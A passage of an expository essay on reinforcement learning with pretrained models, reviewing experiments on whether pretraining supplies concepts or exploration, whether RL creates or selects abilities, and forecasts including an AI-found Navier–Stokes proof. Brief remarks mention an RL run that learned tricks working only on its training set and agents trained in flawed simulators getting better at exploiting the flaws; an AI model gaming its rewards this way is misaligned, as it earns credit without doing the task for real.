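DreamerV3 succeeded in a version of Minecraft with faster-breaking blocks and simpler controls, where even some model-free agents that started from random weights got as far as an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 and these agents also started with no concepts, so a lack of concepts can't be the whole reason that the OpenAI agent with random weights failed to collect logs.

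### Human games in StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) lets us measure several uses of human data separately. StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 games by good players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the finished program was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, and the imitation-only version above 84%.

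They also trained smaller versions on a single map, varying how the human games were used. The ratings below are on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" bot scores 418, and its "elite" bot scores 603.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, only RL | 149 |
| Imitation, no RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
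| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, AlphaStar couldn't match the easiest bot, even though every game had a clear winner and it played an opponent of its own strength, which had helped AlphaZero so much. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops. If the agent started building aircraft, it would play worse until it had also learned to use them, and it is very unlikely to carry out the thousands of correct steps by chance.

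The middle rows help separate concepts from exploration. A network that has learned to imitate people already has whatever concepts the human games can teach it. If concepts were the main benefit of the human data, RL should have improved quickly from there, but it added only 84 points. The penalty, which kept the agent trying the things people try, added another 380. It may also have kept the network from forgetting some of its concepts, so the separation isn't perfect. Vinyals and colleagues describe the human data as an aid to exploration and diversity.

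The cause of the jump from 149 to 936 remains unclear because imitation supplied both concepts and habits, as it did in Minecraft. A network trained only to predict what happens on the screen, without seeing anyone's actions, would have concepts but no habits. Baker and colleagues point out this difference between their method and video prediction. Starting RL from such a network would be more informative.

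### Adding a language model

Pretraining on text also mixes the two, but it doesn't directly teach a network the habits of any particular game. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) used a text-only version of BabyAI, a grid world with keys, balls, boxes and doors. The agent reads a goal such as "go to the green ball" and descriptions such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward", then picks one of six actions, including "turn left" and "pick up".

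The agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million weights. It sampled each action according to how likely the model was to write the words for that action next. RL then adjusted the whole network. The researchers also used the same RL method to train a network of the same size that kept only the pretrained representations of individual words and started with random weights everywhere else.

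The pretrained model succeeded in 80% of its attempts after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. The network without pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million. This is close to the experiment needed to test the concept view, but the comparison exaggerates the value of concepts. Without pretraining, the network had to learn to read as well as to act, from a reward that came only when it succeeded. Its size may also have been a disadvantage. A much smaller network that saw the grid as numbers instead of sentences reached nearly 40% in the same number of steps, though this was still far below the pretrained model.

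Pretraining had limits here too. The agent learned to go to objects and pick them up, but not to open locked doors reliably. To open one, it had to find the key of the same color and discover that the action called "toggle" opens the door. The language model's training text surely mentioned keys and doors many times, but that didn't make the behavior easy to learn. A version with 80 million weights gained little from pretraining.

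Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, added a language model to an agent that already had a learned world model. Their baseline, UniZero, plans much as MuZero does. PriorZero asks a language model which first moves look sensible and averages its answer with the network's own preferences:

$$P(a) = 0.5\,\pi_{\text{world model}}(a) + 0.5\,\pi_{\text{language model}}(a)$$

Suppose the network assigns 70% to north and 20% to west, while the language model assigns 10% to north and 80% to west. The search starts from the averages, 40% for north and 50% for west. The language model doesn't contribute to the later steps of the search, because those are predicted internal states with no text for it to read. After the world model has trained for a while, its value estimates are used to train the language model, and training then alternates between the two.

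In one example, the agent kept walking north into a closet and back out. The world model still favored north, but the language model used the text to identify that the hallway was to the west, and its suggestion broke the loop. PriorZero learned substantially faster than UniZero in two of four text adventures and finished ahead in the other two. Xiong and colleagues then changed one part of PriorZero at a time and tested the effects in the dungeon game Zork I and an easier game, Detective.

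| Change to PriorZero | Result |
|---|---|
| Language model's weights stay fixed | Helps early, then levels off at a lower score |
| Language model trains from the start, before the world model is any good | Mediocre in Detective, collapses in Zork I |
| No written reasoning before the choice | Training breaks down numerically |
| Larger language model (7 billion weights instead of 3 billion) | Faster and better in Zork I, less stable in Detective |
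| No search ahead | Collapses in both games |

The failed versions had only one run each, so small differences mean little, but the collapses are hard to attribute to luck. The first row looks like Sutton's pattern, in which human knowledge helps at first and then hinders progress. The remedy was to let the knowledge change with experience rather than leave it out. The last row shows that advice from a language model didn't replace planning.

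PriorZero's gain was much smaller in BabyAI, where its average reward over 18 levels was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for UniZero. This small lead seems to come from one level, where UniZero learned nothing and PriorZero scored 0.96. That level would add about 0.05 to the average, so UniZero was probably slightly ahead on the other 17. Both agents could choose whole skills such as "go to red ball 1", while Carta and colleagues' agent had to choose individual turns and steps. A language model has less to add when the designers have already supplied the objects and the skills.

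### When meaning made no difference

Some results seem to contradict the idea that meaning matters. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, trained an RL agent from random weights on 12 text adventures. In one version, they replaced each description and command with its own fixed list of random numbers. The same text always got the same numbers, but changing one word produced an unrelated list, so a person would find the game unplayable.

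| What the agent received | Share of points at the end of training | Best share in any attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 21% | 38% |
| Only the name of the location, with commands in words | 12% | 35% |
| Meaningless codes | 25% | 39% |

The agent with codes did worse than the agent with words in only one of the 12 games, and in another the agent with codes scored almost twice as much. The two agents also scored about the same when the researchers varied the games' random events.

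This is weaker evidence against the concept view than it seems. The agent with words also started with random weights, so it began without knowing what any word meant. As with Dubey and colleagues' RL agent, the change hid knowledge the agent never had. The experiment shows that the agent could memorize which commands had earned points in which situations, and that any distinct labels were enough for this. The game interface also reduced how much the agent had to memorize by listing the commands that would work at each step.

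Memorizing was not enough when the game changed. Yao and colleagues built another version of the agent that read the text and also had to work out, from the descriptions before and after a move, which command had caused the change. They trained it on Zork I, froze the part that reads, and trained the rest for 10,000 steps on Zork III. It scored about 1 point, compared with 0.3 for the agent with codes and 0.4 for the best agent trained on Zork III alone for ten times as long. These scores are tiny in a game worth 7 points, but they are evidence that knowledge carried over. The ordinary agent trained on the text transferred even worse than the one with codes, so reading the text was not enough to produce this result.

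In Detective, the agent with codes ended with 290 of the 360 points, the same as the agent with words. An agent can evidently do well in this game without understanding language, so it is a poor test of what a language model contributes.

A second line of work, on offline RL, found that pretraining can help for reasons unrelated to meaning. In offline RL, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and never acts during training. Reid, Yamada and Gu found in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) that a network pretrained on language learned better from recordings of tasks that involve no language. This result alone could also be evidence that text teaches very general concepts, useful even for tasks without words.

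*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that this explanation isn't needed. It replaced Wikipedia with sequences that a program generated from made-up probabilities. The resulting agent outperformed the one pretrained on Wikipedia, with a quarter as many pretraining updates and 3% of the pretraining time. Five minutes of similar pretraining also improved a Q-learning agent with a simple network. The gains hardly depended on how the program generated the sequences.

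Optimization is the remaining explanation for these gains, because the sequences don't describe anything that could teach concepts, and an offline agent doesn't explore. Pretraining presumably left the weights in a range from which further training works better, although the researchers leave the exact cause open. This effect may account for some of the difference in any experiment that compares a pretrained network with a randomly initialized one. Carta and colleagues' comparison would be more convincing with a third network, pretrained on meaningless sequences.

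### Telling the three effects apart

Several smaller experiments by Carta and colleagues help show where the pretrained model's advantage came from, though most had only two runs per condition. One varied the number of actions available to an agent learning to walk to an object. Three actions were useful, and the others, such as "sleep", did nothing for the task. After 50,000 steps, the pretrained model had almost no lead over the next-best agent when only the three useful actions were available, but its success rate was 35 percentage points higher when there were nine. Most of its early advantage therefore came from more efficient exploration, because pretraining helped it avoid useless actions.

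In another experiment, researchers kept Flan-T5's pretrained weights but replaced its output layer with a randomly initialized one with one output per action. This agent kept all of the model's internal concepts but lost its tendency to choose sensible actions. For about 250,000 steps it did no better than networks without pretraining, and then it suddenly outperformed them. The concepts apparently helped only after the agent had learned to connect them to actions.

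The researchers also swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", so the model's habits led it the wrong way. It did worse at first, then learned roughly as fast as in the normal game. Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that pretraining supplied concepts as well as habits. If it had supplied only habits, the wrong ones should have done lasting damage. Instead, the model could correct two words and keep using what it had learned about where things were.

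But some of its knowledge depended on particular words. The trained agent could still find objects with unfamiliar names, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered its success rate by only 13%. Replacing the names of the actions with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", lowered it by 87%, to 12%. In French, the agent succeeded 2% of the time, far less than an agent that chose at random. An agent with a full concept of moving forward should have coped better with a synonym.

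Xiong and colleagues came close to a direct comparison by trying a language model in different roles in Detective. In one version, it only turned the text into numbers for a world model, so it supplied concepts but no advice about actions. This agent improved steadily but leveled off below PriorZero, where the language model also suggested moves. A language model that chose all the moves itself, without further training, stayed at a low score, as did one trained by RL alone. Carta and colleagues had used similar RL training, so this result suggests that their success in BabyAI doesn't carry over easily to longer games. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the language models differed in size across roles and Detective is the game in which the agent with codes did so well.

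These experiments partly support the concept view. Prior knowledge can make it possible for RL to learn a task that it otherwise can't learn at all, with the same algorithm and rewards. But where the experiments can separate out the effect of exploration, it accounts for a large part of the gain, and usually for the part that comes first. EMPA's results are consistent with this, since its vocabulary of concepts was of little use without planned exploration.

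Defenders of the concept view can answer that good exploration often depends on concepts. PriorZero's language model could recommend going west only because it had understood a description of a hallway. This is a fair reply for language models, which can give sensible advice about a room they have never seen, but it is less convincing for Minecraft and StarCraft, where the agents could copy what people usually do next. It also implies that the older agents were missing concepts that already influence what an agent tries, rather than concepts alone. If a designer had given one of the 2017 web agents a perfect internal variable for "required field", the designer would still have had to wait for the agent to click on such a field and type in it.

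## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or selects existing ones

If most of the difficulty lies in acquiring concepts, RL on a pretrained model should mainly make the model more reliable at things it can already do. If RL can instead build new abilities, concepts and behavior are harder to separate, and practice might take an agent past the limits of its pretraining. Researchers disagree about the results so far, which come mostly from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

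### Many attempts at the same problem

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will usually fail if it gets only one. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, brings such rare successes to light. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%. Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a benchmark, and which of two models has the higher average can depend on k. Here is an invented example with ten problems.

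| | Success per attempt, six easier problems | Success per attempt, four harder problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 19% | Nearly 100% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 54% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal on every benchmark they tried in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained with RL on mathematics, programming or problems with images. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each got 128 attempts.

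A model with that many attempts might guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, and the RL version for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

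RL also did not make most of the base model's rare successes more common. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and each produced a model whose pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 42%, while pass@256 fell. Distillation, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Supporters of the concept view would expect this, since the model gained new abilities through imitation, while RL only made some of its existing abilities reliable.

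Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model was already likely to write the RL version's solutions. Their evidence is that these solutions had low perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is based on the average probability that a model gives to each token of a text. But this test used only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the few that matter. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token solution have a probability of 1% instead of 50%. The perplexity rises by only 8%, but the solution becomes about 10³⁴ times less likely.

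### Getting more from the base model without training

If RL only makes a model's likely answers more likely, sampling differently from the base model should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

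Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin with "multiply" or "add". "Multiply" leads to one continuation with a probability of 40%, and "add" leads to three continuations with 20% each. Raising the first word's probabilities to the fourth power selects "add" 84% of the time. Power sampling applies the same power to whole responses, so it selects "multiply" 84% of the time, because that word begins the most likely response. This should help with reasoning, where a first step can look promising but lead only to weak continuations.

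No computer can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the result.

1. Write a block of 192 tokens with the base model.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare how probable the old and new versions are under the base model, and use the comparison to decide, partly at random, which to keep.
4. Repeat the rewriting ten times, then add the next block.

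The program never checks whether an answer is correct. Karan and Du compared it with RL on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
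| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

In the first row, which is the most informative, a lower temperature alone produced two-thirds of RL's gain in mathematics, and power sampling produced 87%. The comparison with Phi-3.5-mini is less informative because RL barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety, so its pass@k stayed above the RL version's for every k greater than 1. It generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

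Power sampling has done much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that RL raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10% to 19% on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. On the problems from 2024 and 2025, power sampling did no better overall than always taking the most probable token. Even on the easier mathematics benchmark that Karan and Du used, it recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain across three models. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's results comes from Zhang and colleagues' baseline, which already used a low temperature.

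The AIME result doesn't prove that RL added something the base model lacked, because an exact sampler might have done better. Power sampling is an approximation, and it probably gets worse as responses get longer. Karan and Du's responses in mathematics averaged 679 tokens, while the RL model's AIME responses averaged 6,504. In Zhang and colleagues' test, power sampling nearly doubled the share of responses with no final answer.

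### A few hundred choices

A base model may also be capable of the right reasoning steps but use them at the wrong time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Constantin Venhoff and colleagues studied the internal workings of several models and concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, such as going back to try another approach. In their account, distillation can teach a model new steps, which fits the results of Yue and colleagues.

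Zhang and colleagues located RL's effect more precisely by using a base model and its RL version to generate a single response. At each position, a program compares the two models' most probable next tokens. If they differ, the program inserts the RL version's token; otherwise, the base model generates the token as usual. The models differed at only about 4% of positions, yet this procedure recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on the AIME problems.

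The RL version began its responses with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of that gain. One word can't teach a model any mathematics, so this part of the gain must have come from abilities the base model already had.

The later choices mattered more and were harder to imitate. The RL version wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, usually before checking something, while the base model wrote it 0.3 times. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" every time the base model started a new heading after a formula, accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%, presumably because this interrupted reasoning that was going well. The result supports Venhoff and colleagues' emphasis on timing. But in the successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined, three-quarters of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words like "Wait" made up less than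 3%. Knowing when to stop and check may therefore be only part of what RL taught.

A change to 4% of tokens is also larger than it sounds, because the jointly written responses averaged 6,217 tokens and the RL version therefore chose about 250 in each. Someone who corrected a novice chess player's moves 250 times would be contributing most of the skill. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL version and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. RL had evidently taught the model useful choices but also made its responses less varied, which can hide the benefit of those choices in a pass@k comparison.

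### Tasks the base model never solves

The best-known evidence that RL can do more than select existing abilities comes from *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained a model with RL for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. The trained model could solve some tasks that the base model failed in every attempt. They concluded that RL can discover problem-solving methods entirely absent from the base model.

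Defenders of the concept view can reasonably point to the earlier example of a 20-step task that became possible once RL made each step more reliable. The base model could already take every step, but someone who looked only at finished tasks would see what seemed to be a new ability.

| Success at each of 20 steps | Success at the whole task | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | Effectively 0 |
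| 50% | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 4% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 56% |
| 80% | 1.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 36% | Nearly 100% |

With 1,024 attempts, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time looks nearly incapable of the task, while one that does so 80% of the time looks fully capable. A base model that scores zero may therefore lack only consistency. *ProRL*'s graphs stop at 256 attempts, and the tasks in question seem to need long, many-step answers, for which a low score is the weakest evidence that a model lacks the ability.

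The reply shows that *ProRL*'s results could have come from sharpening steps the model had already learned, but it doesn't show that they did. To find out, researchers need a task in which they can see every step and know which ones the model learned in pretraining.

### Whether a new combination is a new ability

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built such a task from an invented grammar. Its rules replace strings of letters with single letters. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a". They pretrained a small network from scratch on chains of single replacements in both directions, such as "ae" to "c" or "c" to "ae". They then gave it long strings and used RL to teach it to reduce each one to a particular letter. The network earned a reward of 1 if its steps had the right format and ended in the right letter,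 whether or not they obeyed the rules.

The network could write only 256 tokens, and solving the harder problems one replacement at a time took more than that. Making single replacements more reliably would not have solved them, so the network had to find shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above.

After pretraining alone, the network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts. During RL, it first got better at single replacements. Valid shortcuts became more common from about step 5,000, and by about step 12,500 they outnumbered single replacements. The network then reused these shortcuts in new problems.

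Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the network on its own successful attempts. The network improved faster at first and then leveled off. It learned many invalid shortcuts, because a successful attempt can contain a false step and fine-tuning copies the whole attempt. RL made many of these false steps less likely by comparing successes with failures, as it did with the irrelevant tokens in the expense claim.

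The network's ability to build shortcuts during RL depended on its pretraining. In one version, the training data contained as many reductions as in a successful version, but they were scattered among other moves instead of following one another. RL on that network produced few shortcuts. So knowing the individual rules was not enough, and the network also needed to see series of reductions during pretraining.

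The researchers then tested Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens, to make it harder for the model to recall rules it had read, and taught it to remove one operation at a time. On four sets of 40 problems too long to solve this way, the model after RL solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. Before RL, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024. After RL, it also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to "X" in seven of nine circuits, although no example had shown this shortcut and no training problem had required it. Because "Y xor Y" is always false, the model had apparently learned something general about parts of a circuit that never change. Qwen3-4B may still have recognized the disguised logic from its pretraining, whereas the network trained only on the invented grammar had no such pretraining to draw on.

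Whether these shortcuts count as new abilities depends on the definition. Each is equivalent to a series of steps the network could already perform, but if that ruled out a new ability, nobody who knows how the chess pieces move could learn anything new about chess. RL can reinforce only what the model happens to write, but this matters little over many rounds of training. Natural selection also acts only on existing variants, and over many generations it has produced eyes and wings. RL changes what the model is likely to write next, so a shortcut the model was very unlikely to write at first can become likely later.

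By a more useful standard, an ability is new if the base model wouldn't show it in any practical number of attempts and the trained model can apply it to problems unlike those it practiced on. The logic shortcut meets both conditions, at least on a small scale. It is also close to being a concept, since it stands for a recurring feature and works in new situations. Some of the gain on AIME fails the first condition, because a single word was enough to bring it out.

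This weakens the division between concepts and behavior but doesn't remove it. RL did build a new ability, but only from steps the model had learned in pretraining, and only when it had learned them in the right form. This also took thousands of updates, whereas a few hundred can make a language model reliable at a task it barely manages. Selecting an existing ability may therefore take much less training than building a new one.

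### Changing pretraining and RL together

Most of these experiments start from a finished base model, so they can't show how much its pretraining mattered. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pretraining and post-training in chess, where small networks can play reasonably well and a program can evaluate every move. They trained each network in three stages.

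1. Pretraining on records of human games, in which the network learned to predict the next move.
2. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which consisted of possible continuations of the game followed by the correct one.
3. RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct.

The researchers pretrained networks of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, and ran RL from 36 starting points across four of the sizes. They could predict success after RL closely from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a network predicts the next token. Among networks that had the same amount of RL, those with lower loss nearly always did better, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in strength. Networks that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula:

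$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

R is the success rate with one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, and C is the computation used for RL. The first term is the success rate at a fixed reference amount of RL computation, C_ref. The factor g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that computation, and it grows with the number of weights N and, more strongly, with the number of pretraining tokens T. The formula holds only while a network is well below its best possible score.

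These results show that pretraining largely determines what RL can achieve, but RL can still merit a substantial share of the total budget. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest of the four networks. With a small budget, more pretraining was the better choice because RL gained little from a weak starting point.

Shen and colleagues also looked at how RL changed the probabilities of individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought an unlikely correct move into the network's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why RL steadily raised pass@1 while hardly changing pass@16 in the larger networks. But "unlikely" meant a probability below 5%. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 attempts about half the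 time, so many of these discoveries would count as existing abilities in a pass@k test.

The chess results don't isolate the effect of concepts, because records of human games also teach a network which moves people tend to play. The same is true of the Minecraft videos and StarCraft games. Shen and colleagues found the pattern again outside chess, in a language model with a billion weights that they pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that, in a language model with 7 billion weights that was taught chess, several measurements taken before RL predicted how well the model would play afterwards.

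*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* tested how early RL can start. It pretrained a billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and tried RL at many points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's success rate on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by RL. On harder competition problems, RL alone added 5 to 10 points but never caught up with fine-tuning.

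The gains from RL early in pretraining were unreliable. Before 10 billion tokens, runs that differed only in random seed could improve a great deal or not at all, and the researchers reported the best of four. Two such runs earned nearly the same reward in training but did very differently on new problems, so one had probably learned tricks that worked only on the training set. A certain amount of pretraining seems necessary for RL to teach something that generalizes.

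This study also suggests why earlier results conflict. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same problems, RL raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. When RL came directly after pretraining, both rose. The researchers suspect that training on worked solutions leaves little for the model to discover through RL. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to RL. Their pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to have the same effect, or the advantage after direct RL might have disappeared if this study had allowed several hundred attempts instead of 32.

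### Why RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds

There is also a mathematical argument that RL depends on its starting point. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, express it through a property of the base model that they call the likelihood quantile:

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{\alpha:\ \Pr_x\big[q(y^*(x)\mid x)\le \alpha\big]\le \varepsilon\big\}$$

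Here x is a question, y*(x) is its correct answer, q is the probability that the base model gives that answer, and ε is the error rate we are willing to accept. The likelihood quantile is the lowest q among the questions that remain after we set aside the fraction ε with the smallest q.

Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each of 70 questions, a 1% chance on each of 20, and practically no chance on the last 10. If we accept errors on 30% of the questions, the likelihood quantile is 10%. If we accept errors on 20%, it is 1%. If we accept errors on only 5%, it is practically zero, because we can set aside only five of the last 10 questions.

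When the reward depends only on the final answer, the number of answers that RL has to check grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where γ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate right tokens from wrong ones. Going from 30% errors to 20% makes the first term ten times as large. Getting to 5% can take as long as finding the answers by blind guessing, so the cost grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better. This is the corridor agent's wait for its first reward again, spread over many questions.

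Rewarding each step removes most of the difficulty. In the 20-step task with a 10% chance of success at each step, a checker that confirms each correct step immediately cuts the average wait from 10²⁰ attempts at the whole task to 200 attempts at single steps. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simulations, rewarding final answers did not help the model with questions it had almost no chance of answering, but rewarding steps did. However, someone has to know which steps are right, as with the milestones in Minecraft.

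The theory leaves open how much RL can build once it gets started. To keep the mathematics manageable, it assumes that the model's features stay fixed and only the last layer learns, so the model can't form new concepts during RL. It also covers the worst case, in which practice on easier questions doesn't help enough with the hard ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained their network on a mixture in which 60% of the problems were short enough to solve one replacement at a time, and what it learned from these probably enabled its first successes on the longer ones.

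### How far the results apply to frontier models

Nearly all these experiments used open models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and most used short RL runs. Zhang and colleagues took their main RL model from training step 460, and Yue and colleagues trained one of their programming models for 832 steps. Training steps aren't equivalent across experiments, but the network with the invented grammar needed about 5,000 before its shortcuts began to spread. Someone who stopped training at step 1,000 would have concluded that RL only makes the steps a network already takes more reliable. The companies with the strongest models now spend far more on RL than any of these researchers did, so the pass@k results probably understate what RL contributes to those models.

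The dependence on pretraining is more likely to carry over. It has appeared in chess, mathematics and an invented grammar, and there is a mathematical reason for it. A stronger base model occasionally succeeds at more tasks, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. It may also be able to perform more of the steps that RL can combine into new abilities. If so, better pretraining and more RL would each make the other more useful, and trying to separate their contributions would make less sense as models improve.

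The way companies train their models makes it even harder to tell whether RL created an ability or selected an existing one. They can fine-tune a new model on the successful rollouts of an older one. In Yue and colleagues' tests, this kind of distillation raised pass@k at every number of attempts, and the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through extensive RL. A new model may therefore start RL with abilities that RL discovered in an earlier model, and a pass@k test would count them as abilities of the base model.

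New mathematics found by AI is also evidence, but it doesn't show which stage of training made the difference. To find out, someone would have to give a frontier base model thousands of attempts at problems that only its RL version can solve, and read the solutions step by step. Companies rarely give outsiders access to their frontier base models, so for now only their own staff can run that test.

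## How capable future agents may become

Each explanation of why the older agents failed also implies a forecast about the newer ones.

### Four sets of predictions

If most of the difficulty in training a capable agent lies in acquiring concepts, an agent that starts from a pretrained model has already overcome most of it, and RL can keep improving the agent as long as there are rewards to learn from. This argument doesn't limit agents to the best human performance, because a program that passes its tests earns the reward whether or not a person could have written it. Some supporters of the concept view therefore expect agents to surpass the best people at code and mathematics, much as Go programs surpassed the best players through self-play.

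Others who share the view are more cautious and expect agents to do best where they can both use human concepts and check their work automatically. Debugging is an example, because people have written about every common kind of bug and running tests shows whether a fix works. They doubt that automatic checks alone are enough in a field far from anything people have thought about, where an agent would have to find its concepts through RL.

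Researchers who attribute these failures to inaccurate models would expect a future agent to be about as good as the environment it trains in. A proof checker has almost no errors for an agent to exploit, but a simulated customer or kitchen has many. With enough training in a flawed simulator, an agent would mainly get better at exploiting the flaws.

Sutton expects agents to level off if their weights stop changing when training ends, especially in jobs that depend on local knowledge.

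If the view that agents needed a few structured concepts is right, a model that learns patterns from huge amounts of data will still need far more practice than a person does in an unfamiliar environment, while an agent that builds an explicit model of objects and causes should need only minutes.

All four views are consistent with agents having great success in mathematics, where people have written down the concepts, the rules are exact, and checking a formal proof takes little compute. Such success can refute a ceiling at human level, but it can't show which view is right.

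### A proof about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that they do. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite.

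OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents and staff worked.

1. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in around 50 hours.
3. Staff moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
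4. Staff used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them among the groups.
5. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had the proof. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. At 250 words a minute without a break, a person would need more than 700 years to write that much.

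They also had a strategy to build on, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two constructed solutions from an infinite series of layers, each of which behaves well, but which together produce the unlimited speed. Combining the layers made the outside force irregular, though, and the official problem requires a smooth one, so the missing step was a similar series whose combined force stays smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

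There is partial dispute over how much the agents found for themselves. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just solved related problems with several companies' models, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

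### 3SUM and shortest paths

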